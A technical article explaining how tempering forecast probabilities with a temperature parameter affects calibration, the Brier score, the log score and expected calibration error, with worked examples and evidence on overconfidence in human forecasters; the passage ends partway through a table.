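# Tempering answer distributions: when flattening or sharpening probabilities improves calibration and the Brier score

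## What tempering is and how the Brier score judges it

Tempering corrects probabilities that are consistently too extreme or not extreme enough. Suppose a forecaster answers many yes-or-no questions, puts 90% on her preferred answer each time, and is right on 75% of them. Her choice of answers may be as good as anyone's, but her probabilities are too high. Because the error is consistent, someone who knows her record can correct it by reading her 90% as 75%, without knowing anything about the questions. Tempering makes this kind of correction to a whole set of probabilities at once, using a single adjustable number.

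An answer distribution is the set of probabilities, summing to one, that a person or a model gives to a fixed list of possible answers. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the top-ranked answer is right. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if about 30% of the events he rates at 30% happen in the long run, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster who is right less often than her probabilities imply is overconfident, and one who says 60% and is right 75% of the time is underconfident. Dawid also points out that calibration is not enough to make forecasts good. A weather forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which day to take an umbrella.

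### The formula

Write q_1, …, q_K for the probabilities of K answers. Tempering at temperature T replaces each q_k with

q_k^(1/T) / Σ_j q_j^(1/T)

Tempering raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, a temperature below 1 sharpens it, and T = 1 leaves it unchanged. Many papers use the exponent itself as the parameter, written β = 1/T.

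Tempering three answers with probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) at T = 2 raises each probability to the power of one half, which gives the square roots 0.894, 0.387 and 0.224. Dividing these by their total, 1.505, gives about (0.59, 0.26, 0.15). The ratio between any two probabilities shrinks to its square root, so the first answer goes from 16 times as probable as the third to 4 times as probable. Raising probabilities to the same positive power keeps them in the same order, so tempering never changes accuracy.

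With only two answers, tempering divides the log-odds of a probability p, log(p/(1−p)), by T. The forecaster's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, so T = 2 corrects her 90% to exactly 75%. The same temperature would turn a 99% from her into about 91% and a 60% into about 55%. Only her record at 99% and 60% can show whether those changes are right, because T was chosen to fit her 90% forecasts alone.

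As T grows without limit, the exponent approaches zero and the distribution approaches an even split, with probability 1/K for each answer. As T falls towards zero, the top answer takes all the probability (if several answers tie for the top, they share it). Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising T always increases entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, unless the distribution is already even. They also show that most other reasonable measures of spread behave the same way. At every temperature, an answer with probability zero stays at zero and an even split stays even.

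In machine learning, the formula is usually written in terms of logits. A neural network that chooses among K answers first computes a raw score for each, called a logit and written z_k, and then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax: q_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Tempering then means dividing the logits by T before the conversion. This gives the same result as raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. To see why, write Z for the sum in the denominator, so that q_k^(1/T) = e^(z_k/T) / Z^(1/T). The factor Z^(1/T) is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the rescaling. The probabilities don't determine the logits, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but tempering needs only the probabilities, so it also works on those given by a person, who has no logits.

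Mattei and Loureiro add two results that help explain why people choose this rule over others. If the original distribution has a single top answer and no zeros, the tempered version is the closest distribution to it with the required entropy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Among all corrections that are linear in the logits or in the log-probabilities, tempering is also the only one that can never change the top answer. But this limits the errors it can correct. A forecaster who says 50% about events that happen 70% of the time leans systematically towards "no", and no temperature can correct this because tempering leaves a 50% forecast unchanged.

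### Where the exponent and the name come from

Mattei and Loureiro trace the first use of the exponent to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 fitted it to probabilities of yes-or-no events and their outcomes to test calibration. He tested the hypothesis that β = 1. A fitted exponent between 0 and 1 meant, in Cox's words, that the "probabilities vary too much", which is overconfidence. An exponent above 1 meant that they followed the right pattern but did not vary enough. Dawid also credits Cox with suggesting that a poorly calibrated forecaster's probabilities need to be transformed before use. For example, if it rains on 20% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, his audience might do best to hear 20%.

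Dawid's theorem helps explain why the audience, rather than the forecaster, should have to correct the forecasts. A forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid treats this as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster has such faith in himself. For tempering, the theorem suggests that the forecaster should state what he believes and somebody else should keep the record and apply the correction.

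Variants of Cox's test remain common in medical research, where the counterpart of the fitted exponent is called the calibration slope. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* examined four models that estimate COVID-19 patients' risk of death or intensive care. Using data from low- and middle-income countries, it found slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37. All four are below 1, so the models' predictions were on average too extreme, with low risks too low and high risks too high. The slope is usually fitted together with a second number that moves all the risks up or down, so this is not quite tempering, but a slope of 0.37 corresponds roughly to T = 2.7.

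The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics. In a physical system that can be in any of K states, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T). Replacing the energy with the negative of the logit gives the tempered softmax. Raising T spreads probability across the states, and lowering it concentrates probability on the state of lowest energy, which corresponds to the top answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, popularised the term among machine-learning researchers. They used a high temperature to soften a large network's probabilities before training a small network to match them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used the same step for calibration and called it "temperature scaling", unaware of any earlier use for that purpose.

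Tempering an answer distribution is different from changing a language model's sampling temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities for each next token. Tempering an answer distribution adjusts the finished probabilities of complete answers. The two are equivalent when the answer is a single token that the model gives without writing anything else first. They give different results for longer texts, and Mattei and Loureiro construct a small example in which a higher sampling temperature makes the output as a whole less varied.

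### The Brier score

Whether a given temperature is an improvement depends on how one scores the probabilities. The most common choice in forecasting goes back to Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters who studied the scoring system instead of the weather and shaded their forecasts to suit it. His remedy was to take the probabilities for all the possible answers, compare them with a list that has 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others, and add up the squared differences:

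Brier score = Σ_j (q_j − o_j)²

where o_j is that 1 or 0. The average over all questions is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. It runs from 0, for certainty in the right answer, to 2, for certainty in a wrong one.

For yes-or-no questions, most people now use a shorter version, (q − o)², which uses only the probability of "yes". It runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly half of Brier's original. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a forecasting benchmark for language models called Prophet Arena, instead divides Brier's sum by the number of possible answers. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over ten answers scores 0.9 in Brier's form and 0.09 in Prophet Arena's. From here on, Brier scores are in the single-event form (0 to 1) for yes-or-no questions and the many-answer form (0 to 2) for questions with three or more answers, unless another form is noted beside the figure.

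Here is the three-answer distribution from above at several temperatures, with its many-answer score when the favourite comes true and when the outsider does.

| T | Tempered distribution | Score if the first answer is true | Score if the third answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.962, 0.034, 0.004) | 0.003 | 1.920 |
| 1 | (0.800, 0.150, 0.050) | 0.065 | 1.565 |
| 2 | (0.594, 0.257, 0.149) | 0.253 | 1.144 |
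| 5 | (0.437, 0.312, 0.251) | 0.478 | 0.850 |
| No limit | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Flattening worsens the Brier score when the more likely answer is correct and improves it when the less likely answer is. The best temperature depends on how often the more likely answer is correct over many questions, so you can't tell from a single question which temperature was right.

Brier illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 in his two-column form (0.095 in the single-event form). It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored worse, at 0.42 (0.21). The score therefore measures more than calibration. It splits into a calibration loss, from the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and a refinement loss, from forecasts that do not fully separate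 the outcomes. Brier also compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies over a series of 85 forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should "modify or adjust his scale", which amounts to recalibration.

### Why honest probabilities do best

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by stating probabilities other than the ones she believes, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956.

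Some scoring rules look sensible but reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. Suppose her reward is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes "yes" has a 75% chance and reports 75%, her expected reward is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, it rises to 0.75. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this "linear score" has intuitive appeal but is improper.

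For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected single-event score is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1−p), and (q−p)² reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. With more than two answers, the same algebra gives an expected score of 1 − Σ_j p_j² plus the squared distance between the two distributions, Σ_j (q_j − p_j)². The forecaster who says 90% and is right 75% of the time has an expected score of 0.1875 + 0.0225 = 0.21. Tempering at T = 2 lowers the 90% to 75%, which removes the 0.0225.

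Tempering can lower or raise the expected Brier score, depending on how accurate the original probabilities are. Suppose three answers are assigned probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 but come true with frequencies of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Tempering at T = 2 lowers the expected score from 0.615 to 0.555. If the original probabilities were correct, the same tempering would raise it from 0.335 to 0.399.

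A proper score, such as the Brier score, has its lowest expected value when the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so exaggerating them can't lower the expected score further. That makes it a fair guide for choosing T. A proper score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but this doesn't correct overconfidence, because an overconfident forecaster who says 90% already believes it.

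### The log score and expected calibration error

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the answer that came true, averaged over questions. It dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952 and is also strictly proper. (Lower scores are better here, but Gneiting and Raftery reverse the signs so that higher is better.) The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. When a forecaster moves from 90% to 99% on an answer that proves wrong, her Brier score for that event rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while her log score, in natural logarithms, doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% her log score is infinite, and tempering cannot change that because the true answer has probability zero at every temperature. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The temperature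 that gives the best log score therefore may not give the best Brier score.

Machine-learning papers often report expected calibration error (ECE) as well. To calculate it, Guo and colleagues sort the answers into bins by confidence (the probability of the top answer), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If 60 of 100 answers have 90% confidence and 45 of them are right, that bin's gap is 0.15. If the other 40 have 60% confidence and 26 are right, the gap is 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

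ECE is easy to read, but it is not a proper scoring rule. It doesn't measure how the probability is divided among the lower-ranked answers, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. The forecaster in the last example was right on 71 of her 100 answers. If she had put 71% on each, her ECE would have been zero, even though her probabilities would no longer have distinguished the answers she was more confident in from the rest.

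## Theory: when tempering lowers the Brier score

Whether tempering helps on a single question depends on which answer comes true, so the theory deals with averages. Take all the questions on which a forecaster states the same answer distribution q = (q_1, …, q_K), and let p = (p_1, …, p_K) be the frequencies with which the answers come true on them. If ||x||² stands for the sum of the squares of a list of numbers, the formula given earlier for the expected score becomes

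expected Brier score = ||q − p||² + 1 − ||p||²

Tempering changes the stated distribution q but not the true frequencies p. It therefore lowers the expected Brier score exactly when it moves q closer to p, and the score falls by the same amount as the squared distance between them.

### Saying 90% and being right 75% of the time

For yes-or-no questions, the single-event form of the same result is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster who says 90% and is right 75% of the time has an expected score of 0.210, of which 0.1875 is out of her reach. Tempering her 90% at various temperatures gives these results:

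| T | Her 90% becomes | Expected single-event score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.244 |
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.210 |
| 1.5 | 81.2% | 0.191 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 67.5% | 0.193 |
| 4 | 63.4% | 0.201 |
| 5.4 | 60.0% | 0.210 |
| No limit | 50.0% | 0.250 |

The best temperature is 2, but every temperature between 1 and about 5.4 beats no tempering. At the upper limit, her probability falls to 60%, which is as far below 75% as 90% is above it. In general, flattening a stated probability q above 50% helps as long as the result stays between 2p − q and q. When the overconfidence is large, T can therefore be far from its best value and still improve the score. If she were right on fewer than 70% of the questions, even replacing her 90% with 50% would improve her score. If she were right on 88%, only results between 86% and 90% would help, and any temperature above about 1.21 would make her score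 worse.

The same rule applies to underconfidence. For a forecaster who says 90% and is right 97% of the time, every temperature below 1 lowers the expected Brier score. Even rounding her forecasts up to 100% lowers it, from 0.034 to 0.030. Under the log score, that rounding would produce an infinite loss the first time she was wrong.

Raising T also raises 1 − ||q||², the Brier score that a forecaster who believed q would expect, because Mattei and Loureiro's theorem covers this measure of spread. In single-event form it is q(1 − q), so the forecaster who says 90% expects a score of 0.09 but gets 0.21. At T = 2, the expected and actual scores are both 0.1875.

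### Three or more answers

With two answers, tempering at the right temperature can turn any probability above 50% into any other probability above 50%. With three or more answers, tempering can only move the distribution along a single curve, from the even split through the original distribution q to certainty in the top answer, and the true frequencies usually lie off that curve.

Suppose the stated distribution is again (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). If the true frequencies are (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the squared distance starts at 0.060, and T = 2 removes nearly all of it. If the last two frequencies are swapped, so that the truth is (0.60, 0.15, 0.25), the squared distance starts at 0.080, and the best temperature, again about 2, only reduces it to 0.022. Tempering can't remove the rest because the forecaster has the second and third answers in the wrong order, and tempering never changes the order.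 It is still well worth doing here, since it removes almost three quarters of the error.

### Calibration loss and refinement loss

A real forecaster states many different distributions. Suppose that we group her questions by the distribution she stated, and write c(q) for the frequencies with which the answers came true when she stated q. Applying the formula above to each group and averaging over all her questions gives

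Brier score = average of ||q − c(q)||² + average of (1 − ||c(q)||²)

The first average is the calibration loss and the second is the refinement loss. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this split to Sanders. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. They also showed that replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency removes the whole calibration loss and leaves the refinement loss unchanged.

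Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into three terms instead of two. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequencies, so it depends only on the events. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the groups differ from the overall ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. Reliability is Murphy's name for the calibration loss, so a low reliability term is good, despite the name. The refinement loss equals uncertainty minus resolution.

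The forecaster from the ECE example shows how the parts add up. She put 90% on 60 of her 100 answers and got 45 of them right, and put 60% on the other 40 and got 26 right. Scoring each of her chosen answers as a yes-or-no event gives:

| Probabilities used | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.0145 | 0.2035 | 0.2180 |
| 75% and 55%, after tempering at T = 2 | 0.0040 | 0.2035 | 0.2075 |
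| 75% and 65%, the observed frequencies | 0 | 0.2035 | 0.2035 |
| 71% on every answer | 0 | 0.2059 | 0.2059 |

Her stated probabilities score worse than giving every answer 71% would, although they contain some information about which answers are safer. Her overconfidence raises her Brier score by 0.0145, while her ability to tell the safer answers from the others lowers it by only 0.0024 (the gap between 0.2059 and 0.2035). *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the terms in the same way, as differences between the scores of the stated, recalibrated and constant forecasts.

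Tempering at T = 2 fully corrects her 90% forecasts but lowers her 60% forecasts to 55%, when they should have risen to 65%. Her forecasts still improve a lot overall, because the 90% forecasts were further off and there were more of them.

### The most that tempering can gain

Tempering at any finite temperature T can be undone by tempering the result at 1/T. Two different distributions therefore stay different, and the groups contain the same questions as before. The frequencies c(q) in each group don't change, so the refinement loss stays at 0.2035 in the first three rows of the table. Since the calibration loss can't fall below zero, tempering can lower the Brier score by at most the original calibration loss.

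More flexible corrections have the same limit. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that the best possible correction, chosen from all functions of the stated distribution, reduces the loss by exactly the calibration loss. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, had reached the closely related result that no function of a forecast has better resolution than the forecast itself. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert tell users of weather forecasts that statistical correction can always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. A forecaster can lower the refinement loss only by getting more information about the questions or making better use of what she has.

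Tempering can be reversed except at the two extremes of temperature, where 55% and 99% both become 50% or both become 100%. Rounding the results after using a very large or very small temperature can have nearly the same effect.

A calibrated forecaster has no calibration loss to remove, so any temperature other than 1 worsens her expected score (unless all her forecasts are even splits or complete certainties, which tempering doesn't change). It is harder to tell from a limited record how much recalibration could improve a forecaster's score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that dividing the score into its components using a finite sample gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. One reason is that in a small group of questions, such as five, the fraction that come true will rarely match the long-run frequency exactly,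 even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

### Trading calibration against accuracy

The Brier score adds the two losses together, so a forecaster can make up for poor calibration by knowing more. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give an extreme example in which it rains on half the days. One predictor always predicts 50% and is perfectly calibrated. Another predicts 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right then. On the remaining days it predicts 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when the true chance is 49%. The second predictor is slightly miscalibrated, but its single-event Brier score is about 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for the first.

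The forecaster who says 90% and is right 75% of the time has a Brier score of 0.210. A calibrated forecaster who says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time gets the same score, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. In this case, overstating her confidence by 15 percentage points raises the first forecaster's score as much as if she had stayed calibrated but got five more questions in every hundred wrong.

Ranking forecasters by raw Brier scores can put a less accurate forecaster first because of overconfidence that a single temperature would correct. Someone who says 72% and is right 72% of the time scores 0.2016, which beats the overconfident forecaster, who is right more often. Tempering at T = 2 lowers the overconfident forecaster's score to 0.1875 and reverses the order.

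Tempering one forecaster's probabilities changes her calibration loss but not her top answers or refinement loss, so it involves no such trade. Refinement is also a finer measure than accuracy. In the table above, the flat 71% has the same accuracy as the original forecasts but a higher refinement loss.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) use the same split to argue that the Brier score should be the test of expertise. They point out that a forecaster can always make her calibration score as small as she likes, so a low score doesn't show that she knows anything. The refinement loss is the part of the Brier score that reflects expertise. They worry that a forecaster may sacrifice some expertise to look calibrated, for example by forecasting the overall average. Tempering at a moderate temperature avoids that danger, though it seldom removes the whole calibration loss.

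### The effect of a small change in the exponent

Calculus shows which forecasts decide whether a little tempering helps. The exponent β = 1/T is easier to work with than T here. Let ℓ = log(q/(1 − q)) be the log-odds of a stated probability q. Tempering multiplies the log-odds by β, and near β = 1 the probability changes at the rate q(1 − q)·ℓ. The single-event score (q − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, therefore changes at the rate

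2(q − o) · q(1 − q) · ℓ

Averaging over many questions with the same q replaces o with the frequency p. For the forecaster who says 90% and is right 75% of the time, the rate is 2 × 0.15 × 0.09 × 2.197 = 0.059. Lowering β from 1 to 0.9 (raising T from 1 to 1.11) should lower the Brier score by about 0.0059. The exact reduction is 0.0060.

Slight flattening lowers the Brier score of a whole record if the average of this rate over all the questions is positive, and slight sharpening lowers it if the average is negative. The formula applies equally to a 10% forecast and a 90% one, because ℓ has the opposite sign below 50%.

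The rate is the error, q − o, times a weight that depends only on the stated probability. For the log score in natural logarithms, the same calculation gives (q − o)·ℓ, so the weight is the log-odds.

| Stated probability | Brier weight, 2q(1 − q)·ℓ | Log-score weight, ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 82% | 0.45 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 4.60 |
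| 99.9% | 0.01 | 6.91 |

The Brier weight peaks near 82% and almost vanishes near certainty, because a small change in β hardly moves a 99.9% forecast and the Brier score measures that movement on the ordinary probability scale. The log score uses a logarithmic scale, on which lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 99.8% makes a large difference if the forecast turns out wrong, because it doubles the probability of the true answer from 0.1% to 0.2%.

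With more than two answers, each probability changes at the rate q_k(log q_k + H), where H = −Σ_j q_j log q_j is the entropy of the distribution. The expected many-answer score therefore changes at the rate

2 Σ_k (q_k − p_k) · q_k · (log q_k + H)

For two answers, this rate is double the single-event rate. For the stated distribution (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and true frequencies (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the rate is 0.187, so lowering β by 0.1 lowers the expected Brier score by roughly 0.018.

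The sign of log q_k + H determines which answers gain probability as the distribution gets sharper. Answers with a probability above e^(−H) rise at first, and the others fall. In the distribution (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), the threshold is about 0.36, so slight sharpening raises the first two answers and lowers the third. Further sharpening eventually lowers the second answer too. A forecaster with two strong candidates and several weak ones can therefore be underconfident about the pair but right about their relative probabilities. Tempering will then help her only until it starts to separate the pair's probabilities.

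### Why different scores can call for different temperatures

If a forecaster only ever states one probability, the Brier score and the log score have the same best temperature, which is the one that turns her probability into the observed frequency. They can differ once she states several probabilities whose errors call for different temperatures. Suppose that half of her forecasts are at 75% and come true 75% of the time, and half are at 99% and come true 90% of the time. The 75% forecasts need no tempering, while the 99% forecasts need T = 2.1. Any single temperature is a compromise:

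| T | 75% becomes | 99% becomes | ECE | Calibration loss, Brier | Calibration loss, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 99.0% | 0.045 | 0.0041 | 0.072 |
| 1.18 | 71.7% | 98.0% | 0.056 | 0.0037 | 0.044 |
| 1.83 | 64.6% | 92.5% | 0.065 | 0.0057 | 0.015 |

The Brier score is lowest at about T = 1.18 and the log score at about 1.83. Choosing the temperature by the log score would make the Brier score worse than leaving the forecasts alone. The 99% forecasts dominate the log score because they are wrong ten times as often as stated. As the temperature rises, the improvement in the Brier score from correcting them soon becomes smaller than the harm from flattening the 75% forecasts.

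Mattei and Loureiro show that when the temperature minimises the average log score, that score equals the average entropy of the tempered distributions, so the forecaster does exactly as well as her tempered probabilities imply. They also prove that the log score is a convex function of β, which makes its minimum easy to find. The Brier score is not guaranteed to be convex. It levels off as β grows and the probabilities approach certainty, so a search for its minimum needs to cover a wide range of temperatures.

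In this example, ECE is lowest at T = 1, so choosing T by ECE would mean not tempering at all. Raising T to 1.18 improves the Brier score but worsens ECE, because ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, while the Brier score averages their squares. This temperature opens a gap of 3.3 percentage points in the 75% forecasts and narrows the gap in the 99% forecasts by only 1.0 point, from 9.0 to 8.0. The average gap therefore rises, but the average squared gap falls because squaring gives more weight to the large gap in the 99% forecasts.

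ECE also doesn't measure refinement, as we saw with the flat 71%, but tempering at a moderate temperature doesn't change refinement. When such a temperature improves ECE but worsens the Brier score, or the reverse, the cause is how the two scores add up the gaps, how ECE groups the forecasts, or the lower-ranked answers that ECE leaves out.

### Where one temperature fails

Suppose a forecaster answers equal numbers of questions about politics and sport, and gives each answer a probability of 90%. She is right on 75% of the politics questions and 97% of the sport questions. Overall she is right 86% of the time, so the best single temperature is about 1.2, which turns 90% into 86%.

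| | Politics: squared gap | Sport: squared gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated 90% | 0.0225 | 0.0049 | 0.0137 |
| T ≈ 1.2, giving 86% | 0.0121 | 0.0121 | 0.0121 |
| T = 2 for politics, 0.63 for sport | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When calibration loss is measured within each subject, the single temperature lowers the average only from 0.0137 to 0.0121. The sport forecasts get worse because they were already too cautious and flattening makes them more so. A separate temperature for each subject would remove the whole loss and lower the single-event Brier score from 0.1220 to 0.1083, compared with 0.1204 for the single temperature.

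Someone who sees the 90% but not the subject has only one group of forecasts, with a calibration loss of (0.90 − 0.86)² = 0.0016, and T ≈ 1.2 removes all of it. ECE falls from 0.04 to zero, and the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. For this person, the remaining 0.0121 is part of the refinement loss. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues call this part the grouping loss, because it comes from giving the same probability to questions with different true chances. No function of the stated probability can reduce it without other information, such as the subject of the question.

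Tempering can also distort a forecaster's average probability. Mattei and Loureiro warn that flattening every distribution doesn't always flatten their average. Suppose a forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 99.9% on half her questions and 20% on the other half, for an average of about 60%. Tempering at T = 2 changes these probabilities to 96.9% and 33.3%, which raises the average to about 65%, further from an even split. If "yes" was the answer to 60% of the questions, tempering has made her average about 5 percentage points too high.

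Mattei and Loureiro show that, among distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance that goes with the log score. They note that this doesn't hold for other measures. Under the squared distance that goes with the Brier score, some other distribution with the same entropy will generally be closer. The result is a reason to think of tempering as a mild correction, but it doesn't make tempering the best correction for the Brier score.

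### Why the best correction is usually not linear

Tempering multiplies every log-odds by the same number. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, work out when that is the right shape for a correction. Suppose that a forecaster's log-odds for "yes" follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution on the questions where "yes" is true, with mean m₊ and variance s₊², and another normal distribution on the questions where "no" is true, with mean m₋ and variance s₋². Bayes' theorem then gives the correct log-odds for a question on which she states ℓ:

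correct log-odds = aℓ² + bℓ + c

with a = 1/(2s₋²) − 1/(2s₊²) and b = m₊/s₊² − m₋/s₋². The constant c depends on the means, the variances and how often each answer is true.

Tempering has only the middle term, so it is exactly right only if a and c are both zero. For a to be zero, the two variances must be equal. With equal variances, c is zero if "yes" and "no" are equally common and the two means are equal and opposite. In that symmetric case the best temperature is s²/(2m), where m is the mean on the "yes" questions and s² is the shared variance. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 8, T = 2 removes the entire calibration loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves the corresponding result for a simple classifier whose two classes are equally common and symmetric.

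A modest change breaks the symmetry. Suppose the means stay at 2 and −2 and the variance stays at 8 on the "yes" questions but falls to 4 on the "no" questions. The formula now gives a = 0.0625, b = 0.75 and c ≈ −0.10. When the forecaster puts 90% on "yes", the correct probability of "yes" is about 86%, and when she puts 90% on "no", the correct probability of "no" is about 81%. Tempering changes both 90% forecasts to the same new probability, so it can fully correct only one of them.

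A constant term or a squared term would fix this, but either can move a forecast across 50% and so change which answer comes first. Mattei and Loureiro prove that tempering is the only linear correction that never does this, so a more flexible correction must either change some answers or be nonlinear. Changing the answer can help. If events that a forecaster rates at 48% happen 60% of the time, raising those forecasts to 60% improves accuracy as well as calibration.

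Berta and colleagues tested how much the missing terms matter in practice by correcting the probabilities of seven kinds of machine-learning model on 104 datasets with two possible outcomes. They used three train-and-test splits of each dataset, for a total of 2,184 runs. Tempering alone lowered the average Brier score by 0.0018, tempering with a constant lowered it by 0.0026, and tempering with both a constant and the squared term lowered it by 0.0034. Tempering alone thus achieved about half the improvement of the fullest correction. The models were trained on tables of data, so the proportion may differ for people or language models. The three methods did about equally well when there were few questions to fit the correction on, and the advantage of the squared term appeared only with more data.

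The same paper covers 65 datasets with three or more outcomes, where the number of extra parameters grows quickly. Tempering lowered the average Brier score by 0.0024. A full linear correction, in which every answer's log-probability can affect every other answer, lowered it by 0.0046, but only with a penalty that kept the extra parameters small. Without the penalty, a standard version of the full correction raised the average score by 0.0018 because it fitted noise in the data.

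Isotonic regression can fit any correction in which a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one. On the two-outcome datasets, it lowered the Brier score by 0.0025, more than tempering did, but raised the log score by 0.091. It sometimes gave a probability of zero to an outcome that then happened. The penalty for this is at most 1 in the single-event Brier score but has no upper limit in the log score. Tempering never turns a nonzero probability into zero.

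## Studies of human forecasters: when to flatten and when to sharpen

In laboratory experiments on confidence, people who report 90% confidence on questions with two possible answers are usually right between 70% and 80% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence means flattening their probabilities with a temperature between about 1.6 and 2.6. Averages of several people's probabilities tend to be underconfident and need sharpening with a temperature below 1, which forecasters call "extremizing".

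### Overconfidence in single judges

In the usual experiment, a subject chooses between two answers and states a probability from 50% to 100% that the choice is right. The researcher groups the choices by stated probability and counts how many in each group are right. When people said they were certain, they were right about 80% of the time, both in a spelling task and on true-or-false questions of general knowledge.

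Tempering leaves answers of 100% unchanged, so someone has to lower them first, and the new figure affects the choice of T. Bringing "certain" down to 80% takes T = 3.3 if it is first read as 99%, and T = 5 if it is read as 99.9%.

The size of the error depends on how hard the questions are. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, describes a 1977 experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. The subjects were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. The gap shrinks as questions get easier, and when people are right more than about 80% of the time, they often become underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. A temperature fitted to hard questions will therefore flatten probabilities too much on easy ones, which may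 even need sharpening.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting made this objection in 1991, and Juslin developed it in later papers. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is further north by asking which has colder winters, and this works for 80% of all pairs. She is calibrated if she says 80%. But quiz writers like exceptions such as Rome, which is slightly further north than New York despite its milder winters. If a quiz contains so many exceptions that she gets only 60% right, she looks overconfident and the best temperature is 3.4. Using that temperature on randomly chosen pairs would turn her correct 80% into 60% and raise her expected Brier score by 0.04.

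Griffin and Tversky showed in 1992 that the selection of questions can't account for all the overconfidence in such experiments, and some remained when other researchers removed the selection effect. The objection still matters for tempering, because a temperature works less well the more the questions it corrects differ from those used to fit it.

### Random error makes stated probabilities too extreme

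A judge can be overconfident without being biased towards high confidence. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) starts with a judge whose private probabilities are perfectly calibrated but who adds random error when she states them.

Suppose a forecaster's well-founded probabilities, meaning those her evidence supports, are 25%, 50% and 75%, equally often, and events happen at those rates. Each time, she is equally likely to report the well-founded probability correctly, multiply its odds by 3, or divide its odds by 3.

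| She states | Share of her forecasts | Well-founded probabilities behind them | Events that happen | Her forecast after tempering at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1/9 | all 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 2/9 | half 75%, half 50% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
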